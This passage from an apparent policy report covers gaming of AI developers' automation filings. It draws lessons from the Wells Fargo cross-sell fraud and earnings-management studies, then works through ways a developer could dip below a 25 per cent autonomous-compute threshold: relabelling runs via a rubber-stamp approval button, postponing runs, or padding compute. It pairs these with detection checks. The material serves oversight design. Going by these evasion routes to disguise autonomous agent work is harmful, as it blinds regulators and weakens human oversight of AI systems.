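| Distribution of compute, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, forecasts | The regulator | Every quarter, or monthly for compute |
| Industry average for agents' share of compute | Everyone, as a range | A year later |
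| Task logs, experiment details, vulnerabilities not yet fixed | Examiners, on the developer's premises | During an examination |

If the regulator lets a developer withhold a figure that is normally public, the published report should show that it was withheld and give the reason in general terms. The confidential figures would be valuable to anyone trading a listed developer's shares, so the statute should bar officials and examiners with access to those figures from owning shares in any of the developers.

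## Detecting and discouraging gaming

The more a filing matters, the more a developer gains from gaming it, which means making its figures look better without changing what they are meant to measure. Gaming need not involve a false number. A developer can relabel work, so that the same agents running the same experiments fall into a different category. It can delay work until after a quarter closes. It can also change its real activity, for example by running unnecessary experiments because the extra compute makes its agents' share look smaller. Someone who knows what to look for can usually detect relabelling and delays from complete logs. Logs are less useful for detecting changes in real activity, because they accurately record the work but may not show why the developer did it.

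### The Wells Fargo cross-sell metric

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, used to report how many of its products an average household held. It called this its cross-sell metric and presented growth in the metric as proof that it was selling customers what they needed. But its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the metric included these accounts until the bank closed them. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $500 million for misleading investors, according to the SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020).

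Some of the growth came from relabelling, and the bank admitted the details in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. The metric rose by 0.11 products per household during 2013. Of that increase, 0.04 came from accounts for sending money abroad, which the bank had added to the count without telling investors, and 0.07 came from accounts and products that had been idle for at least a year. The annual report announced record cross-sell. When SEC staff later asked how the bank calculated the metric, the bank described the figure as products that customers "used", although executives knew that many were unused.

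The bank also seems to have used timing. The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, alleged that she approved delays in removing unused accounts, sometimes so that the removal would coincide with an event that raised the metric.

The changes in real activity did the most harm to customers. Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff opened accounts in customers' names and moved the customers' own money into them to make the accounts look funded. A bill-payment account counted towards an employee's target only after the customer had used it to make a payment, so staff talked customers into making a token one. A payment would normally suggest that the customer wanted the account. An automation rule that treats a run as supervised once a person has approved it could fail in the same way.

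By late 2015 Tolstedt's team at Wells Fargo had calculated a better figure, "active cross-sell", which left out unused products. It came to 5.17 when the published metric was 6.13. The gap would have been wider if the team had not redefined a household in a way that raised the new figure. The bank considered publishing the new figure but never did, partly because executives feared that investors would ask about past sales practices. A regulator should therefore ask an AI developer for every version of a metric that its managers have seen, including unpublished ones. It should also ask whose pay depends on the metric, because growth in cross-sell affected the pay of some Wells Fargo executives.

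### Research on earnings targets

The Wells Fargo fraud is one exposed case, so it can't show how common gaming is. Accounting researchers have looked for signs of gaming across thousands of companies. If nobody manipulated profits, the number of companies should change smoothly from one narrow band of profit to the next. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. It estimated that 30 to 44 per cent of companies heading for a small loss manipulated their earnings to report a profit, and that 8 to 12 per cent of those heading for a small fall in profit did so to report a rise.

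The gap could also appear without manipulation if managers work harder to reach a target just above zero. *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses* (LSE Business Review, 2016) suggests that companies set internal targets that rule out a small loss.

In a survey of executives reported in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), 80 per cent said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. To keep earnings smooth, 78 per cent would sacrifice long-term value. Executives preferred such measures to permitted accounting choices. The survey took place in late 2003, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua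 School of Business. That was soon after the Enron scandal, so some respondents may have been reluctant to admit to accounting tricks. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) concluded that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroyed more value than recent high-profile frauds had.

If executives prefer to change real activity, stricter accounting rules could make the problem worse. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) tested this in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, using 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. They predicted each company's accruals, the part of its profit not yet received or paid in cash, and treated any difference from the prediction as a possible accounting adjustment. They also predicted its cash flow, production costs and spending on items such as research and advertising.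 If a company spent $8 million on research and advertising when $10 million was normal for its size and industry, the $2 million shortfall counted as a sign of real manipulation, although the company may have had a good reason for the cut.

Signs of accounting manipulation rose until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 and then fell, while signs of real manipulation did the opposite. Cohen and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the Act or the scandals and prosecutions of those years caused the change.

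In *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) replicated the study with mixed success. They found that the trends depended on some of the researchers' choices, and that there was less substitution between accounting and real manipulation after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that real manipulation fell after the reforms, while accounting manipulation eventually returned to its old level. It is therefore plausible, but far from settled, that restricting one kind of manipulation pushes companies toward another.

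A regulator of AI developers should look for both, but it can't use the same method. Cohen and colleagues estimated what was normal only for industries with at least eight observations in a given year, and five developers would be too few.

### Investors who want high figures and regulators who want low ones

Wells Fargo's executives wanted their metric to go up, but an AI developer may want a high automation figure for investors, who hope for faster progress and lower costs, and a low one for a regulator whose rules tighten as automation rises. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. No US law yet ties a duty to the level of automation, so for now developers probably have more reason to overstate it than to understate it, but a legal threshold would change that.

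Companies already face this conflict when they report profits, because they want to show shareholders a large profit and the tax authority a small one. Since the 2004 tax year, US corporations with at least $10 million in assets have generally had to file Schedule M-3, where they start from the profit in their financial statements and list each item that makes their taxable income different. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million to shareholders. Tax law lets it write off new machines faster than its accounts do, which reduces this year's taxable income by $30 million but will reverse later. It also earned $10 million in tax-free interest. Its taxable income is therefore $60 million, and both figures are accurate. If it had instead reported taxable income of $35 million, the tax authority would know to ask about the unexplained $25 million.

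Requiring developers to reconcile their public claims with the official figures in an automation filing would serve the same purpose. If a developer told investors that agents use 38 per cent of its research compute, and told the regulator that autonomous agents use 23 per cent, it would have to explain the 15-point difference. It might say that people supervised the runs that account for the difference, and the regulator would then know which runs to examine. This would work less well than M-3, because a developer could avoid it by describing its use of agents to investors without giving figures.

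A company can sometimes be more honest when it wants two audiences to believe opposite things. Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, modelled a company that makes claims nobody can verify and wants investors to be optimistic about its market but a potential rival to be pessimistic. If only investors were listening, the company would boast regardless of the truth, and they would ignore it. When the rival is listening too, a boast can be believable because it risks drawing the rival into the market. Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, notes that fear of competitors, which usually discourages disclosure, can increase it here. At best, though, readers learn only roughly how good the company's market is.

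The same reasoning applies to AI if a regulator takes the rival's place. Suppose a heavily automated developer would gain $8 billion if everyone believed it was heavily automated, and the stricter rules that followed would cost it $6 billion. It would tell the truth because the gain exceeds the cost. A lightly automated developer might gain only $3 billion from the same belief, since it would soon disappoint its investors, and the rules might cost it $4 billion, so it would also tell the truth.

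The result fails if the rules cost much more for developers that automate more, which is likely if the rules restrict what agents may do. Suppose the rules would cost a heavily automated developer $10 billion and a lightly automated one $1 billion. Each developer then wants to be mistaken for the other, and nobody can believe either. The result also fails if one audience matters far more than the other.

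Most importantly, investors and the regulator have to receive the same statement. A confidential filing lets a developer tell investors one thing and the regulator another, which removes the conflicting incentives that made its claims credible. Giving the regulator a copy of every figure that investors receive would partly restore those incentives, though investors still would not see the filing.

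### A developer at 26 per cent

Imagine a law that requires extra safeguards once autonomous agents use 25 per cent of a developer's research compute. In one quarter a developer uses 100 million chip-hours for research. Autonomous agents account for 26 million of these, and agents whose runs a person supervises account for another 12 million. The developer could get below the threshold in any of these ways:

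| What the developer does | Reported share | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabels 3 million chip-hours of autonomous runs as supervised | 23 ÷ 100 = 23% | The share for all agents, which stays at 38% |
| Postpones 2 million chip-hours of autonomous runs until the next quarter | 24 ÷ 98 = 24.5% | Weekly totals and the dates on queued jobs |
| Adds 5 million chip-hours of needless experiments that people run | 26 ÷ 105 = 24.8% | Autonomous agents' own compute, which stays at 26 million, and signs that nobody used the results |

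Relabelling is the easiest of these. The developer adds an "approve" button that a person must click before each of 4,000 agent runs can start, then reclassifies those runs, which use 3 million chip-hours, as supervised. If each approval takes four seconds on average, approving all the runs takes less than four and a half hours of work.

The next table compares the quarters before and after the change. It assumes that the amount of work stayed the same, that people already approved 16,000 supervised runs a quarter at an average of 11 minutes each, and that every new approval took less than ten seconds.

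| Measure | Before the button | After the button |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents' share of research compute | 26% | 23% |
| Supervised agents' share | 12% | 15% |
| All agents' share | 38% | 38% |
| Runs that a person approved | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Average time per approval | 11 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Approvals that took less than 10 seconds | 1% | 21% |
| Total time people spent on approvals | 2,933 hours | 2,938 hours |

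The developer can now report 25 per cent more approved runs, but its staff spent only five more hours on approvals. The average time per approval reveals much less, because it combines the new approvals with thousands of careful ones. The regulator should ask for the spread of approval times, and for separate figures on any runs that changed category.

Quick approvals can have innocent explanations. The approver may have studied the plan the day before, or the agents may seldom propose anything wrong. So the regulator also needs to know what the approvals achieved. Suppose approvers refused or changed 8 per cent of the older requests but only two of the 4,000 new ones. The drop could mean that they had stopped reviewing carefully, or that the new runs were simple and rarely went wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest recording whether staff found each defect during review, after review or only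 once the work was in production. If serious faults in the 4,000 runs kept turning up after review, the approvals probably provided no real check. An examiner could test this directly by secretly adding flawed requests to the queue.

Dates help show intent. The permission list should record when the developer introduced the button. If that was two weeks after an internal dashboard first showed 26 per cent, officials should ask for the messages in which staff discussed the change.

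The law can also make gaming less worthwhile. If every safeguard starts at 25 per cent, a developer at 26 per cent gains a lot from a tiny change in its figures. Phasing in the safeguards between 20 and 30 per cent would reduce that gain. So would keeping them in force until the share has stayed below 20 per cent for four quarters. Basing the threshold on the compute of all agents would make the button useless, but it would also remove the reward for supervising agents properly. A better rule would keep the threshold on autonomous work and count a run as supervised only if the approver had enough time and information to refuse it. A developer that responded by having people study each run, and sometimes stop one, would report a lower share because it had supervised its agents properly.

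### Looking for manipulation with only five developers

Burgstahler and Dichev's test compares the number of companies in each narrow band of profit with the average of the two neighbouring bands. Suppose a sample of 20,000 annual reports should have about 300 in the band just below zero but has only 200. Chance would typically change that number by about 20, so a shortfall of 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

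Five developers filing every quarter produce 20 reports a year. Suppose their figures for autonomous agents are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50 per cent, and the regulator sorts them into bands two percentage points wide. Each of the 25 bands would contain 0.8 reports on average. The band just above the 25 per cent threshold would be empty about 44 per cent of the time even if nobody manipulated anything, so an empty band would be almost no evidence of manipulation.

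Waiting for more reports doesn't solve the problem. After five years there would be 100 reports, and the chance of an empty band would fall below 2 per cent if every report were independent. But a developer at 18 per cent in one quarter will probably be near 18 per cent in the next, so the reports wouldn't be independent. Research methods, and probably the threshold itself, would also have changed several times by then.

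The regulator can still use the test within a single developer, because one developer may run thousands of agent jobs in a quarter. If the rules required human approval for any run above 1,000 chip-hours, a cluster of runs at 990 and a gap just above 1,000 would suggest that staff were splitting up or trimming jobs to avoid needing approval. Engineers' preference for round numbers could also affect the pattern, so the regulator should compare it with the pattern from before the rule.

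Judgement calls can also provide evidence of gaming. A developer has to decide how to classify unusual runs, and it should log each decision and its effect on the reported share. If each decision were equally likely to raise or lower the share, the chance that at least nine out of ten would lower it would be about 1%. A mostly favourable record isn't proof of gaming, since one sensible principle may settle several similar cases, but it gives an examiner a place to start.

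The regulator could check for manipulated timing and relabelling without a large sample. To check timing, it could ask for the figures on a few days that it picks after the quarter has ended, since a developer can prepare for the last day of a quarter much more easily than for a random day in the middle. To check relabelling, it could compare each changed figure under the old and new methods, since it would already have both versions.

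### A checklist for judging a filing

An awkward answer to one of these questions is a reason to ask for records, not proof of gaming.

- **Labels:** Has any definition, category or source of data changed? What would the figure be under the old method?
- **Thresholds:** Is the figure just on the convenient side of a limit? If so, which runs changed category during the quarter, and who approved the change?
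- **Amounts:** Did the share fall because agents did less, or because the total grew?
- **Paired figures:** What else should have moved? More supervised work should bring more hours of review and, usually, some refusals.
- **Timing:** Did agents' use of compute dip before the quarter closed and jump afterwards?
- **Other audiences:** What has the developer told investors, customers and job applicants about the same work, and can it reconcile those claims with the filing?
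- **Internal versions:** Which figures do managers look at, and did they consider publishing a less flattering one?
- **Rewards:** Does anyone's pay, promotion or compute budget depend on the figure?
- **Gaps:** Which rows are blank, withheld or newly discontinued, and would bad news in any of them change the overall picture?
- **Checks:** Which figures did an outsider test, who chose the sample, and did the developer refuse any requests?
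- **Track record:** Have the developer's past forecasts and corrections mostly erred in its favour?
- **Blind spots:** What could have gone wrong with human oversight this quarter without changing any number in the filing?
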